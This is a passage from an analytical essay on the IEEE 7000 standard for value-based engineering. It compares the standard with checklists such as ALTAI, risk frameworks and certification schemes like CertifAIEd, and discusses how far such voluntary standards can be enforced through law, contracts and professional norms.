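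Bednar and Spiekermann have a reasonable answer to the complaint that they mostly counted ideas. This part of the process is meant to change early ideas, and a company can design against a harm in advance only if its planning identifies that harm. They don't expect every value to end up in the product, but they want teams to consider more values before managers decide what to build.

The evidence is fairly good that people who answer VBE's questions think of many effects that they leave out of a roadmap. It is still unclear whether they think of more effects than people who are simply asked what could go wrong, and whether any of these ideas reach the product. Bednar writes that the student data influenced both VBE and IEEE 7000. Because the same data helped shape the method and later served as evidence for it, a test with new data would be especially useful.

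Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) go further and say that the method leads to "more sustained investments". To support that, they would have to follow real investments over several years.

Winkler notes that nobody had developed the same software in parallel under different methods. Doing so is expensive, and the teams may differ in skill and motivation. With enough teams, random assignment would even out those differences. Suppose 30 teams receive the same brief for a telemedicine app. Ten use IEEE 7000, ten follow their usual process, and ten get as much extra time as the IEEE 7000 teams but only a plain instruction to work out whom the app could hurt and how. If the third group does as well as the first, the benefit comes from the time and attention, and companies could get it more cheaply.

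Outside experts would rate the harms on each team's list without knowing which method the team had used. The researchers would then check whether the team had written a requirement for each serious harm, built a control and met its own threshold. After that, they would test the apps with patients, including older and uninsured people. They could measure how many patients understood what they had agreed to, how many gave up before reaching a doctor, and whether these numbers were worse for some groups. They would also have to record staff hours and any decision to abandon a project, since stopping a harmful product is a success that a user test wouldn't show.

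A large number of users can't make up for a small number of design teams. If 10,000 patients tried two apps, the researchers would know precisely how each app performed, but the difference between the apps might be due to one talented designer.

A cheaper option is to rate requirements instead of finished products, as Winkler did, but with experts in place of students. A company with many products could also train its teams in random order and compare trained teams with those still waiting. Either would be clearly better than counting ideas, though only the company's trial could show what happens to users.

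Researchers could start with the old student data. The students listed 121 adverse effects for the courier app, which was modeled on the delivery company Foodora. The press later criticized Foodora for its tough policies and low hourly wages. Comparing the students' list with what couriers later reported would show how many of the predicted harms occurred and which harms the students missed.

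## How IEEE 7000 differs from self-assessment checklists and developer guidance

Nobody has yet tested whether a team does better with IEEE 7000 than with a simple instruction to work out whom its product could hurt. Many organizations use something in between, such as a checklist, a scored questionnaire or a risk framework. Most of these are easier to start using than IEEE 7000, but teams that use them identify different concerns and keep different records.

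### Questions, scores and frameworks

The EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) is a list of questions written by an independent expert group that the European Commission appointed. In 2019 the group published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for AI systems: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. It then turned the requirements into questions and piloted them. The pilot included fifty in-depth interviews with companies and two public questionnaires, according to DataEthics.eu's *New assessment list for trustworthy AI*. The final list dates from July 2020 and is still current. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* page has it as a PDF and links to a web tool.

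Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI* explains the web tool. Some questions are only for describing the system, some lead to recommendations, and others have the organization rate its own compliance. The guide suggests a mixed team of developers, data scientists, lawyers, managers, procurement officers and the staff who will work with the system. It doesn't mention the people the system will make decisions about. At the end, the tool draws a chart with a score for each requirement and lists its recommendations. Only the organization sees these results, and ALTAI's expert group doesn't guarantee that a system with good scores meets the requirements.

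Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a scored questionnaire that federal departments complete for systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The government has revised it several times since 2019, and recent versions have 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk score places the system at a level from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as having a human make the final decision. Departments must publish the results.

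The tool also deducts 15% from the risk score if a department earns at least 80% of the points for risk-reducing measures. A system with 55% of the possible risk points would be at level III, but the deduction brings it to about 47%, which is level II. A department just above a threshold therefore has a good reason to take more precautions, or at least to report more.

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts an organization's work on risk into four functions and has no score. Under "govern", the organization sets policies and responsibilities. Under "map", it describes the system's setting and the people it may affect. Under "measure", it tests and tracks the risks, and under "manage", it decides which ones to treat and how. The organization chooses how much risk it accepts. NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023 and added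 a profile for generative AI in July 2024. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) lists the profile as useful reading.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI across an organization. To conform, a company needs an AI policy and clear responsibilities. It must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. Outside auditors can certify that the company conforms. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the 2023 edition as current in July 2026, along with a 2025 standard for certification bodies.

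When Soler Garrido and colleagues compared IEEE 7000 with other international standards, including those from ISO and IEC, they singled out how prescriptive and product-oriented it is. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, covers a company's management, so a customer can learn little from it about any one product.

| Instrument | What the organization does | What it has at the end |
|---|---|---|
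| ALTAI (2020) | Answers questions under seven requirements | A private chart of scores and a list of recommendations |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Answers questions that carry points | A published impact level from I to IV |
| NIST framework 1.0 (2023) | Organizes its work on risk under four functions | Documents of its own choosing |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Runs a management system for AI | Policies, assessments and audit records, possibly a certificate |
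| Ethics by Design 1.0 (2021) | Applies six fixed principles in each phase of development | A plan of ethical tasks and records of design decisions |
| IEEE 7000-2021 | Collects and ranks values and derives requirements from them | A Value Register |

### Ethics by Design in EU-funded research

Of these instruments, Ethics by Design is the closest to IEEE 7000 in method. Dainow and Brey wrote *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* at the Commission's request for research projects that develop or use AI. Version 1.0 dates from 25 November 2021. Applicants for EU research funding don't have to follow it, but they can use it to show that they have dealt with ethical concerns.

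The guidance has five layers, from the abstract to the specific. The first contains six principles, which largely match ALTAI's seven requirements. The second turns these principles into requirements. Fairness, for example, requires that data about people represent the target population or be sufficiently neutral. The third contains tasks for developers, such as setting up a formal process to check for bias after they import a dataset. In the fourth, the team fits these tasks into its usual way of working, whether agile or not. The fifth contains tools, such as a standard datasheet describing where a dataset comes from.

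The tasks span six phases, from setting objectives to testing. As in IEEE 7000, the team consults outside stakeholders before it settles the requirements, and it treats ethical requirements like any others. Dainow and Brey also set stricter demands when the stakes are higher. A system that approves personal loans must be able to explain each decision, while one that manages appointments needs less transparency.

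The main difference is that the six principles are fixed. A system that violates them counts as unethical, whatever its stakeholders say. If the system's aim is fundamentally incompatible with the principles, the project should not go ahead. The government agency that wanted to track dissidents would have to stop in the first phase. The agency could still misjudge its own project, but in EU-funded research it would also need someone else's approval.

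### An applicant-screening tool

In this invented case, a company is developing a tool that ranks applicants for call-centre jobs. The tool reads CVs and scores recorded answers to three questions, and employers then interview the top 20%.

The company first spends an afternoon on ALTAI. Five of the questions, in paraphrase, get these answers:

| Requirement | Question | The team's answer |
|---|---|---|
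| Human agency and oversight | Could users rely too much on the system? | Possibly. The manual tells recruiters to check the ranking |
| Transparency | Do you explain the system's decisions to its users? | Yes. Recruiters see the three factors that counted most |
| Fairness | Do you have procedures to avoid unfair bias? | Yes. We compare results by sex and age |
| Fairness | Can people with disabilities use the system? | We haven't tested the recordings with people who stammer |
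| Societal well-being | Could the system cause workers to lose skills? | No |

The fourth answer is useful because it shows that the tool might mark down good applicants for the way they speak. The first answer points to another problem, since few recruiters will read the manual. The company gets a middling score for fairness and some general advice on avoiding bias and training users.

The team then starts on IEEE 7000, where it has to write a concept of operations that assumes the tool has won a large share of the market. If most call centres in a region use the same tool, an applicant it ranks near the bottom is shut out of a whole line of work. A team that thinks only about its first customer can easily miss this.

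The company invites recruiters, an employment adviser and several recent applicants to the workshops. One applicant, who has returned to work after two years of cancer treatment, answers the utilitarian question by saying that software like this would never have let her explain the gap in her CV. A recruiter, answering the virtue question, admits that he would soon stop reading applications himself. On the duty question, a developer says that nobody should be turned down unless a person has looked at their case.

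The team names respect as a core value, with the chance to explain oneself as a demonstrator. In its pilot data, only 12 of the 150 applicants who had been out of work for more than a year (8%) made the top 200, compared with 188 of the other 850 (22%). The team writes an EVR requiring recruiters to read an applicant's explanation of such a gap before rejecting them, with a threshold of 95%. The threat is that recruiters will just confirm the tool's ranking, so as a control the tool hides the ranking until they have recorded their own opinion. In a second pilot, recruiters read 132 of 150 explanations (88%), so the requirement is recorded in the register as unmet.

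ALTAI's question about bias is broad enough to include career gaps, but the team answered it for the groups it already had in mind. A workshop guest with a gap in her CV had to raise the problem. Nobody in the workshops had a speech impairment, so that issue appeared only in the ALTAI answers. Different guests would have led to different findings, and an invented case can't show which method usually finds more.

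IEEE 7000 and ALTAI leave different records regardless of the guests. If a rejected applicant complains a year later, the company can look up in the IEEE 7000 register what it decided about career gaps, how well the control worked and who accepted the remaining risk. Its ALTAI results would show only that it had given itself a middling score for fairness.

### Do lists of values narrow what a team sees?

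Spiekermann thinks a team should not start from a list, partly because lists are too short. *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (Spiekermann, 2021) gives the example of two voice assistants. In 2017, when a user said "I am so sad", Amazon's Alexa replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle them, while Yandex's Russian assistant replied that nobody had said life was fun. The first answer promotes compassion and the second toughness, and children may grow up with either. An analysis of 84 sets of AI principles found that the most common values were transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, accountability and privacy, but a developer could not work out from these how an assistant should answer a sad child.

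She is right about that, but longer lists do better. Dainow and Brey's list requires that systems not purposely encourage attachment or addiction. A team working from that requirement would at least have to discuss the cuddle, though it would still need another way to decide what the assistant should say instead.

Her other reason is that a list "primes" people to look for the values on it and overlook the ones that matter most in the case at hand. The evidence is a comparison between two groups of innovation management students in Vienna who analysed the fashion shop's location app. One group had a list of values that included privacy and named privacy as the app's most important ethical challenge. The other group, the students who talked to the shop's customers, had no list and named help as the most important value.

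The groups differed in two ways, since one used the list and only the other visited the shop. The visit alone could explain the result, because anyone who talks to older people in a large, crowded shop will hear that they want help. In the German version of the story, Spiekermann (2021), in *Value-based Engineering*, mentions that the group with the list also used other aids. The published accounts leave out both the group sizes and who decided which students went to the shop.

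The two answers are compatible, because privacy can be the biggest ethical challenge of an app whose main benefit is help. The later check against the law raises the priority of privacy anyway. The students with the list had reached that concern sooner, but they missed a good reason to build the app.

So the comparison is decent evidence for visiting customers but very weak evidence against lists. To separate the two effects, a teacher would need four groups with enough students in each: list only, visit only, both, and neither. If the students who had both still talked mostly about privacy, that would support Spiekermann's argument. Priming is plausible, and testing for it this way would cost little.

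There is also some evidence that lists miss less than she suggests. *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (Bayerl et al., 2026) reports on six European cases in which participants worked out ethical principles for their own settings. They arrived at 12 principles with 37 components, and the principles generally fit well with ALTAI. However, people who already know ALTAI may well produce principles that resemble it, which would be priming again.

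### The case for lists

The 71 Vienna students who tried VBE's three questions hardly thought of the environment and overlooked the teddy bear's electronic waste, which is a good argument for lists. ALTAI has a separate requirement on societal and environmental well-being. Dainow and Brey want teams that build AI into physical products to consider the materials and what happens when the product is taken out of use. A student with either document would have had to think about the waste.

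This matters most for rights. In IEEE 7000, privacy or equal treatment comes up if a stakeholder mentions it, or if the team finds it in the law or existing guidelines when it completes and ranks the values. A good team will find it, but a careless one may not. With a checklist, even a careless team has to read the question, so it can't claim that nobody raised the issue, though it may still answer badly.

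Checklists also cost little to use. ALTAI is free, and a small company can work through it without hiring anyone or recruiting stakeholders. In the telemedicine case, by contrast, sorting the participants' remarks alone took several days.

A shared list also lets outsiders compare firms. In December 2025 the European Fund and Asset Management Association (EFAMA), an industry body, released the second version of a standard template for its members to assess their uses of AI. The template is meant for firms of all sizes (EFAMA, 2025). If fifty asset managers answer the same questions, a reader can see which have no plan for a system that fails. Fifty Value Registers would be much harder to compare because each would contain a different set of values.

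### What happens when people fill them in

Self-assessments can be compared only if different people give similar answers about the same system. In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud tested this in 2026 on a Norwegian platform for second-hand goods, which uses a bought-in AI system to recommend products. The three researchers, with backgrounds in human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, first practised on one requirement and discussed their difficulties. Each then completed ALTAI separately, while two senior employees of the platform completed it together.

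The scores varied widely. For transparency, one researcher's answers scored 0, the other two researchers' around 3, and the employees' about 4. Only technical robustness scored fairly low for everyone. Tokas and colleagues conclude that the charts are useful for starting a discussion but don't measure how trustworthy a system is.

Part of the reason is that nobody knew enough about the recommender. The platform had bought it off the shelf, and even the platform's own staff couldn't answer some questions about how it worked. The web tool has no "don't know" option, so everyone had to guess. Better documentation would reduce the guessing, but it wouldn't help where people disagree about values, such as how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

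There is little direct evidence on whether teams answer honestly. The employees in Norway gave their system high marks for privacy and transparency but only about 1 to 1.5 for everything else, including fairness and accountability, so they didn't simply flatter themselves. But they had little reason to cheat, because the researchers kept the company anonymous. A supplier that has to show its scores to a customer has more reason to cheat, and so does a Canadian department that has to publish its level, although publication also lets outsiders catch false answers.

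The researchers asked the employees how useful the exercise had been for evaluating the recommender, and whether it had given them insights that would affect the service. The employees answered "very little useful". They thought the questions were for companies that develop their own algorithms. The recommendations were general, and one suggested a stop button, which makes sense for a robot but not for an online shop. The tool also doesn't show which answers led to which recommendation, so a company can't easily tell what to fix first. The researchers, however, found that the process uncovered concerns and helped them understand the system.

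This is one system at one company, and it was a hard case for ALTAI because the platform hadn't built the system. But the complaint is common. AI4Europe's *ALTAI assessment tailoring approach* describes small and even large firms that struggle to apply ALTAI to their own sector. A working group from six research projects has written extra explanations and examples to help them.

IEEE 7000 has not been through the same test. Teams that use it would surely differ too, as the Vienna students did. That is less of a problem when collecting ideas, because a team can combine several people's ideas, whereas it can't do much with one score of 0 and another of 4. For the later steps, such as ranking values and setting thresholds, it would be useful to know whether two teams with the same stakeholders end up with similar requirements.

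### Using them together

A team can use both a process and a list, but the order matters if the priming argument has any merit. Spiekermann and Winkler require the Value Lead to keep lists from steering the team, and the easiest way to do that is to hold the workshops first and go through ALTAI afterwards, before anyone ranks the values. This fits IEEE 7000, whose last ranking criterion is that the organization considers existing ethical guidelines. In the screening case, the team would add access for people with speech impairments as a demonstrator of fairness. It would then write an EVR for it, which would give a vague recommendation a threshold, a test and someone responsible for it.

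For a minor product, the company could reasonably fill in ALTAI first and start the longer process only if the answers were worrying. To limit priming, the people who filled in the list could stay out of the workshops.

The processes in IEEE 7000 end with design, so a management system is useful afterward. The company could include the register in its regular audits under ISO/IEC 42001 and check every year whether recruiters still record an opinion before they see the ranking. Without a check like this, a control that worked at launch can stop working without anyone noticing.

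Some guidance combines a process with a list. Dainow and Brey attach a checklist to Ethics by Design, and AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) includes both a checklist and a guide to identifying the people a system affects. The Commission has recommended both kinds of instrument to EU research projects. It strongly encouraged them to use ALTAI before the EU's AI Act applied, and in the same instructions asked them to consider ethics throughout development, according to the European Society of Endocrinology's *Artificial intelligence* page. Soler Garrido and colleagues suggest something similar for IEEE 7000. They write that, to support the AI Act, the standard would need European values built in, and conformity checks would have to prioritize those values. Organizations using the standard would then no longer be entirely free to choose the values themselves.

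An organization still has to work out such combinations for itself. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a document that could help, called "Guidelines on tools for handling ethical issues in AI system life cycle". In a July 2024 talk, *AI ethics in European standardisation*, Tartaro (2024) listed it among the committee's AI ethics projects, separately from the standards the Commission had requested. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported it as work in progress in December 2025, and Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July 2026. It will be a technical specification, which ranks below a full European standard.

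Going by the title, the guidelines will cover the whole life of a system and more than one tool. They would be most useful if they specified which instrument suits each stage and how to carry its results into the next, for example how to turn a worrying ALTAI answer into a requirement with a threshold. They could also specify when a checklist is enough. Another catalogue of tools would help much less, because companies already have plenty to choose from.

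Other documents may fill part of the gap. ISO's *Artificial Intelligence — Example template for documenting ethical issues of an AI system* is a committee draft that would give teams a form to fill in at each stage of a system's life. A European standard on the skills of AI ethicists came out in 2026. Its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), has an annex with sections on the joint edition of IEEE 7000 and a newer ISO/IEC standard for assessing the impact of AI systems. An ethicist who knows both standards could advise a company on when to use each, even if the guidelines on tools take several more years.

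## What enforcement can mean for a voluntary standard

A company that knows about IEEE 7000, ALTAI and the other instruments can still decide to use none of them. IEEE can't punish it for that, so any consequences have to come from regulators, the courts, or the company's own customers or staff. An enforcement effect is any consequence that leaves a company worse off for ignoring a standard, such as a fine, a lost contract, or an engineer's refusal to approve a design.

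### Who can complain and what the offender loses

| What gives the standard force | Who can complain | What the offender can lose |
|---|---|---|
| A law that cites it | A regulator, and sometimes competitors or the people affected | Money, or permission to sell the product |
| A contract that requires it | The buyer | Payment, the contract, future orders |
| A certificate that depends on it | The certifier, or anyone who alerts the certifier | The certificate and any sales that rely on it |
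| A court that uses it to judge reasonable care | Someone the product has harmed | Damages |
| A profession that expects it | Colleagues, employers, professional bodies | Reputation, a job, membership |

The people whose values IEEE 7000 is supposed to protect often depend on someone else to complain when a company doesn't follow it. Suppose the company with the applicant-screening tool tells its customers that it follows the standard but never consults any applicants. If its contract with a call centre requires the standard, the call centre can withhold payment or cancel. A rejected applicant can't do either, because she isn't a party to the contract. She would need a law that makes the standard relevant, or a court willing to accept that a careful company would have consulted people like her.

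Enforcement also requires someone to detect the violation. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, distinguish between features that outsiders can detect with enough observations, such as bias in a system's decisions, and features they can't detect without inside information. They call the second group "Potemkin attributes" and include in it whether a company developed its system according to ethical standards. A screening tool, for example, looks the same to outsiders whether or not its developers held an ethics workshop. Enforcing IEEE 7000 therefore requires access to the company's records, through an audit clause, a court order or an employee willing to disclose them.

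### How many AI programmes have any enforcement mechanism

Legal scholars use the term "soft law" for programmes that create substantial expectations but that governments can't directly enforce. These include private standards, codes of conduct, certification schemes and principles. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University compiled a database of 634 such programmes for AI, published between 2001 and 2019. *How soft law is used in AI governance*, their Brookings summary, reports that the public sector created 36% of them and that about 30% of all the programmes publicly mention an enforcement or implementation mechanism.

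About 190 programmes have a public enforcement mechanism. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant says about two-thirds have none, which would leave about 210. The figures are close, but neither counts programmes that anyone enforces. The researchers' classification, set out in *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts employee training, a budget and an internal "champion" for the programme as mechanisms, alongside third-party verification. IEEE 7000 would probably qualify because it gives a project a Value Lead, though a Value Lead can't do anything about a company that ignores the standard.

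The database has other limits as a guide to IEEE 7000. It ends two years before the standard came out. Recommendations, strategies and principles make up 79% of the entries, while 60 entries are standards and 16 are certification or voluntary programmes. A declaration of principles is less likely to include an audit than a standard is, so the share for standards alone may be higher than 30%. The database also records the mechanisms written into programmes, not their use, so one that nobody has ever used counts the same as one that has led to companies losing their certificates.

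Still, the research helps explain when soft law works. *Soft law 2.0* names insurance, grants and publication in leading journals as things an organization may comply with soft law to get. Marchant's example is stem cell research, where top journals require authors to show that they followed agreed standards. The journals didn't need a law to do this because they controlled something researchers wanted. Video game publishers, by contrast, created a rating system to keep the government from regulating them.

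Without an incentive of this kind, only concern for reputation enforces a voluntary standard. According to the Federation of American Scientists, for example, a company that deviates from the voluntary risk assessments under US Executive Order 14409 officially faces public scrutiny but no legal penalty.

### What a claim of conformance means

An organization can claim conformance to IEEE 7000 without anyone's approval. The claim is true only if the organization meets every "shall" requirement, or whatever subset the standard allows a user to claim. Clause 4 covers these conditions. The claim doesn't cover the introduction or the annexes.

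To back up the claim, the organization needs evidence for each requirement. Clauses 7 to 11 make this fairly straightforward because they use the same layout for each of the five processes: purpose, outcomes, activities and tasks, inputs, and outputs. A careful organization would match each task to a record. It would need the concept of operations, a list of who took part in the workshops, the ranking of values and the reasons for it, the EVRs, the controls, and a Value Register that connects them. Without records, it couldn't prove its claim even if it had done the work.

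Conformance also doesn't guarantee a good product. The company with the screening tool missed its threshold for reading applicants' explanations, but it could probably still claim to conform, because it had derived the requirement, chosen a control, tested it and recorded the shortfall. A customer couldn't infer from that claim that the tool treats applicants fairly.

People can also disagree about whether a company has conformed. Suppose the company consulted two applicants and the call centre thinks two is too few. IEEE does not test products against IEEE 7000, and it states in its notices that it does not respond to requests to interpret its standards. An individual member can't settle the matter on its behalf either, because anyone who presents information about a standard at a lecture or seminar, even someone who wrote it, has to make clear that the views are personal. IEEE will consider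 a proposal to change the wording, but that would help only in a later edition. The call centre would do better to name an expert in the contract to decide such disputes, or to specify how many applicants the company must consult.

### A proposal to let one certificate stand for several standards

A company that uses several IEEE standards has to prove conformance to each one separately. P7999, the project on ethics oversight within organizations, is meant to reduce this work. In an interview published by IEEE, one of the project's volunteers imagines a company that wants to show a regulator it conforms to six standards, including IEEE 7000, 7001, 7010 and 7014. The regulator would check that the company holds a certificate under IEEE 7999 instead of auditing its documents six times.

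Accepting a certificate instead of checking conformance itself would save a regulator money, but the regulator would learn less. The planned certificate would state that an organization practises ethical oversight of AI, but it wouldn't necessarily show that the team behind a particular product had consulted the right people or met its thresholds. For IEEE 7001, the regulator would still have to ask which level of transparency the product reaches for each group. IEEE 7010 is only a recommended practice, so it is unclear what conformance would involve. A regulator will also accept evidence of conformance only if it has a reason to ask for it, and the certificate can't create that reason.

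IEEE authorized the project in September 2024, and the group, with 111 voting members, had held three meetings by April 2025. Soler Garrido and colleagues reviewed some of IEEE's existing certification criteria for the European Commission and concluded that they could in future serve as a basis for checking compliance with AI regulation.

### The CertifAIEd mark

Those criteria belong to IEEE CertifAIEd, a certification programme for AI products, services and systems that IEEE has been developing since 2018. (IEEE also certifies individuals under the same name.) The programme has four sets of criteria, which IEEE (2021) defines roughly as follows:

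- Transparency: the developer is open about the values embedded in the design and the choices it made.
- Accountability: the people and organizations that designed a system remain responsible for what it does, even if it learns.
- Algorithmic bias: the developer prevents systematic errors that lead to unfair outcomes.
- Privacy: the system respects people's private lives and public identities.

IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification* describes the procedure in four steps. First, an authorized assessor and the applicant agree on the scope. They then profile the product's ethical risks and benefits to determine which criteria sets apply. Next, the applicant collects evidence for each criterion, gets feedback from the assessor, and submits a document called a "Case for Ethics". Finally, a separate certifier reviews the document, writes a report and, if satisfied, issues the certificate and the mark.

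The final document shares its name with an annex to IEEE 7000, and the German testing company TÜV SÜD says the criteria derive from IEEE 7000. The programme began three years before IEEE approved the standard, so the criteria can't come entirely from the finished version, though the programme's developers may have drawn on drafts. The mark is separate from conformance to IEEE 7000.

| | Conformance to IEEE 7000 | CertifAIEd product mark |
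|---|---|---|
| Object | The process a team followed for a product of any kind | An AI product, service or system |
| Source of the values | Stakeholders, law and existing guidelines | Four fixed sets of criteria, chosen according to risk |
| Who makes the judgement | The organization itself, unless someone demands an outside check | An assessor and a separate certifier |
| Main evidence | Outputs of the five processes, including the Value Register | The Case for Ethics |

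A company could earn the CertifAIEd mark without ranking values or keeping a Value Register. A team could also follow IEEE 7000 fully, conclude that helpfulness matters most for its shop app, and find that CertifAIEd has no criteria for helpfulness.

### Vienna's email classifier

In November 2021 IEEE announced that the City of Vienna had become the first city to earn the mark. The product was an email classifier at Wien Energie, an energy company in the city-owned Wiener Stadtwerke group. Customers sent the company more than a thousand emails a day, and someone had to skim each one and assign it to one of about 15 categories. Even at less than 30 seconds per email, this took one person's entire working day. The new system sorted the emails, but a member of staff still read each one and decided how to answer it.

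Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at Wiener Stadtwerke, described the assessment in a blog post for IEEE. The company explained the system to five IEEE experts, who rated how likely the system was to undermine each of 26 values, including dignity and trust. They classed the system as low-risk and chose accountability as the most relevant set of criteria. Because the risk was low, the company had to address only 43 of the criteria in that set. Some were technical, such as error analysis, and others concerned the organization, such as avoiding delay and indifference.

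Wiener Stadtwerke collected evidence for each criterion, including software documentation, screenshots and meeting minutes. The resulting Case for Ethics ran to 150 pages, which the slides by Neppel, Schabus and colleagues (2022), in *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, describe as quite a bit of work. The experts then reported how far the company had met each criterion and what it could improve. They also confirmed that the system deserved certification.

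The low rating seems right, because someone on the wrong team would presumably notice a misfiled email and pass it on. Concentrating on one set of criteria also made sense. But the publicity suggested a broader examination. The announcement listed all four sets and credited the mark to the city, which runs far more consequential systems than an email sorter. It also quoted the group's deputy director general, Peter Weinelt, who said that data protection must come first and that this was why the company had its program certified. The assessment didn't use the privacy criteria, but IEEE still used the quotation in *How Small Businesses Can Build Trust Through AI Ethics Certification*.

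Wiener Stadtwerke doesn't treat the certificate as a substitute for law. It writes that "strict, binding and effective regulations are indispensable" for computer systems that make decisions autonomously, and then mentions the certification.

### How many products pass or fail

The other case with published details is Digicust, an Austrian logistics start-up. TÜV SÜD (2024) announced in October 2024 that it had issued Digicust its first certificate under the programme. The assessment took about a year. As IEEE words it, the certificate applies to version 06.2024 of the software and refers to an assessment report issued to the applicant. IEEE gives no warranty and accepts no liability for the certification.

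Assessors are easier to count than certified products. Business Wire reported 167 authorized assessors in 28 countries in November 2024, and by July 2026 IEEE's online list had grown to about 300 names, including Ali Hessami, who chaired the IEEE 7000 working group. IEEE's programme page links to a registry of certified products but doesn't show how many there are, how many applicants have failed, or whether IEEE has ever withdrawn a mark. In 2026 IEEE's European office was still using Vienna as its notable example, which suggests that few well-known products have followed.

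Even an honest programme of this kind might report almost no refusals. The assessor tells the applicant which evidence is weak before the certifier sees it, so a company that is about to fail can fix the problem or drop out. The number of companies that started an assessment but never finished, and the number of products that changed because of the feedback, would both be more informative than the number of refusals. Whether IEEE withdraws marks also matters, because a company that already holds the mark has little to fear from the programme if IEEE never takes one away.

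### The charge of ethics washing

Critics of AI ethics programmes call it "ethics washing" when a company proclaims ethical goals to improve its reputation but doesn't act on them. A certificate can make this worse if it gives a company an official-looking mark without real scrutiny. *Soft law 2.0* warns of the same danger for programmes that lack incentives and ways to demonstrate compliance.

IEEE replies that a company with the mark isn't "just making empty promises", because a third party has checked its system against recognized criteria. According to the slides for the Vienna case, independent scrutiny also identifies shortfalls as well as strengths. Cihon and colleagues cite some evidence that certification can work this way. Studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices, and that companies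 with those practices performed better. These are correlations, which may arise partly because well-run companies are more likely to seek certificates.

Cihon and colleagues also draw on this research to identify conditions that keep certificates reliable. Qualified independent assessors should use their own evidence as well as the applicant's documents, and should repeat their checks over time. Failing should have serious consequences, but the assessment shouldn't be so burdensome that good companies stay away.

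CertifAIEd meets these conditions only in part. A separate certifier makes the final decision, which is a safeguard because the assessor has spent months helping the applicant. But the applicant supplies the evidence. In Vienna, the experts judged a file the company had compiled about itself, and nothing in Schabus's account suggests that they tested the classifier on emails of their own. The mark for Digicust covers a single version of a product that will keep changing. A company that fails loses time and fees but little reputation, because the public doesn't find out. IEEE has promised more for its newest certification, which covers children's AI products. *Responsible AI for Children* (IEEE, 2026) describes such products as "independently tested and continually accountable".

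Nobody outside IEEE supervises CertifAIEd assessors the way accreditation bodies supervise certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. The accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand, for example, has approved four companies to certify against that standard (Lagonsin, 2026, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*). If one of them issued certificates too freely, the body could withdraw its approval. IEEE writes the CertifAIEd criteria, authorizes the assessors, licenses the material and promotes the mark, so it would have to discipline a programme it earns money from.

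The charge is strongest against a cheaper label that IEEE introduced alongside full certification. For an annual fee of $999, a qualified assessor can carry out a "basic review" and let the customer use an "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" logo. The customer pays $499 a year for a place in a registry and can later upgrade to full certification for $2,999. IEEE says openly that these reviews don't meet the requirements for certification, but on the same page it says that the label "proves company dedication to ethical AI", when it proves only that the company paid for a review. Many buyers will not know the difference between "assessed with" and "certified".

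The charge is weaker against full certification. Wiener Stadtwerke had to document 43 points and was criticized on each, which is more scrutiny than most email software receives. But outsiders can't judge how thorough the assessment was, because the applicant receives the report and decides whether to share it. A reader of Schabus's post who was considering the framework asked to see the full report and the lists of values and criteria. IEEE could answer much of the charge by publishing, next to each mark, the criteria sets the assessors used and a summary of their findings.

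### The argument in premises

If IEEE won't enforce its standard and its mark certifies something else, any pressure to use IEEE 7000 has to come from elsewhere. One argument about where it comes from runs as follows:

1. No law compels an organization to use IEEE 7000.
2. Professional norms influence what engineers do.
3. Buyers can make the standard binding on their suppliers, and some do.
4. Therefore, whatever enforcement effect IEEE 7000 has comes mainly through professional norms and procurement.

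The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, because a law can give a standard weight without compelling anyone to use it, for instance if a court treats compliance as a sign of reasonable care. The missing premise is that such indirect legal effects are small compared with the other two. It is safer to leave certification out of the argument, since a company that never applies for a certificate loses nothing unless a buyer, an insurer or a legislator asks for one, and the pressure to get certified therefore comes mostly from them.

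The second and third premises also have to be true of IEEE 7000 in particular. Engineers may care a great deal about their profession's norms without having heard of this standard. Buyers can write it into a contract, but whether they do has to be checked in actual tenders and contracts, and a handful of examples would not make procurement a main channel. Even if the conclusion is true, "mainly" only compares the channels with one another. Norms and procurement could account for nearly all of the standard's enforcement effect, and that effect could still be close to zero.

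## Law: where IEEE 7000 has legal weight and where it has none

The argument's first premise is that no law compels an organization to use IEEE 7000. Lawmakers can make a private standard mandatory. Many US states, for example, have written the National Electrical Code, which a private association publishes, into law, so electricians there have to follow it. The EU's AI Act doesn't make IEEE 7000 mandatory, or even the standards that European bodies are writing specifically for the Act. But following one of those European standards gives a company a legal advantage that following IEEE 7000 doesn't.

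### What a harmonised standard does

Apart from the uses it bans outright, the AI Act is strictest with systems it classes as high-risk, such as tools that screen job applicants or score people's credit. The company that provides such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, inform users, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. The Act states these requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards.

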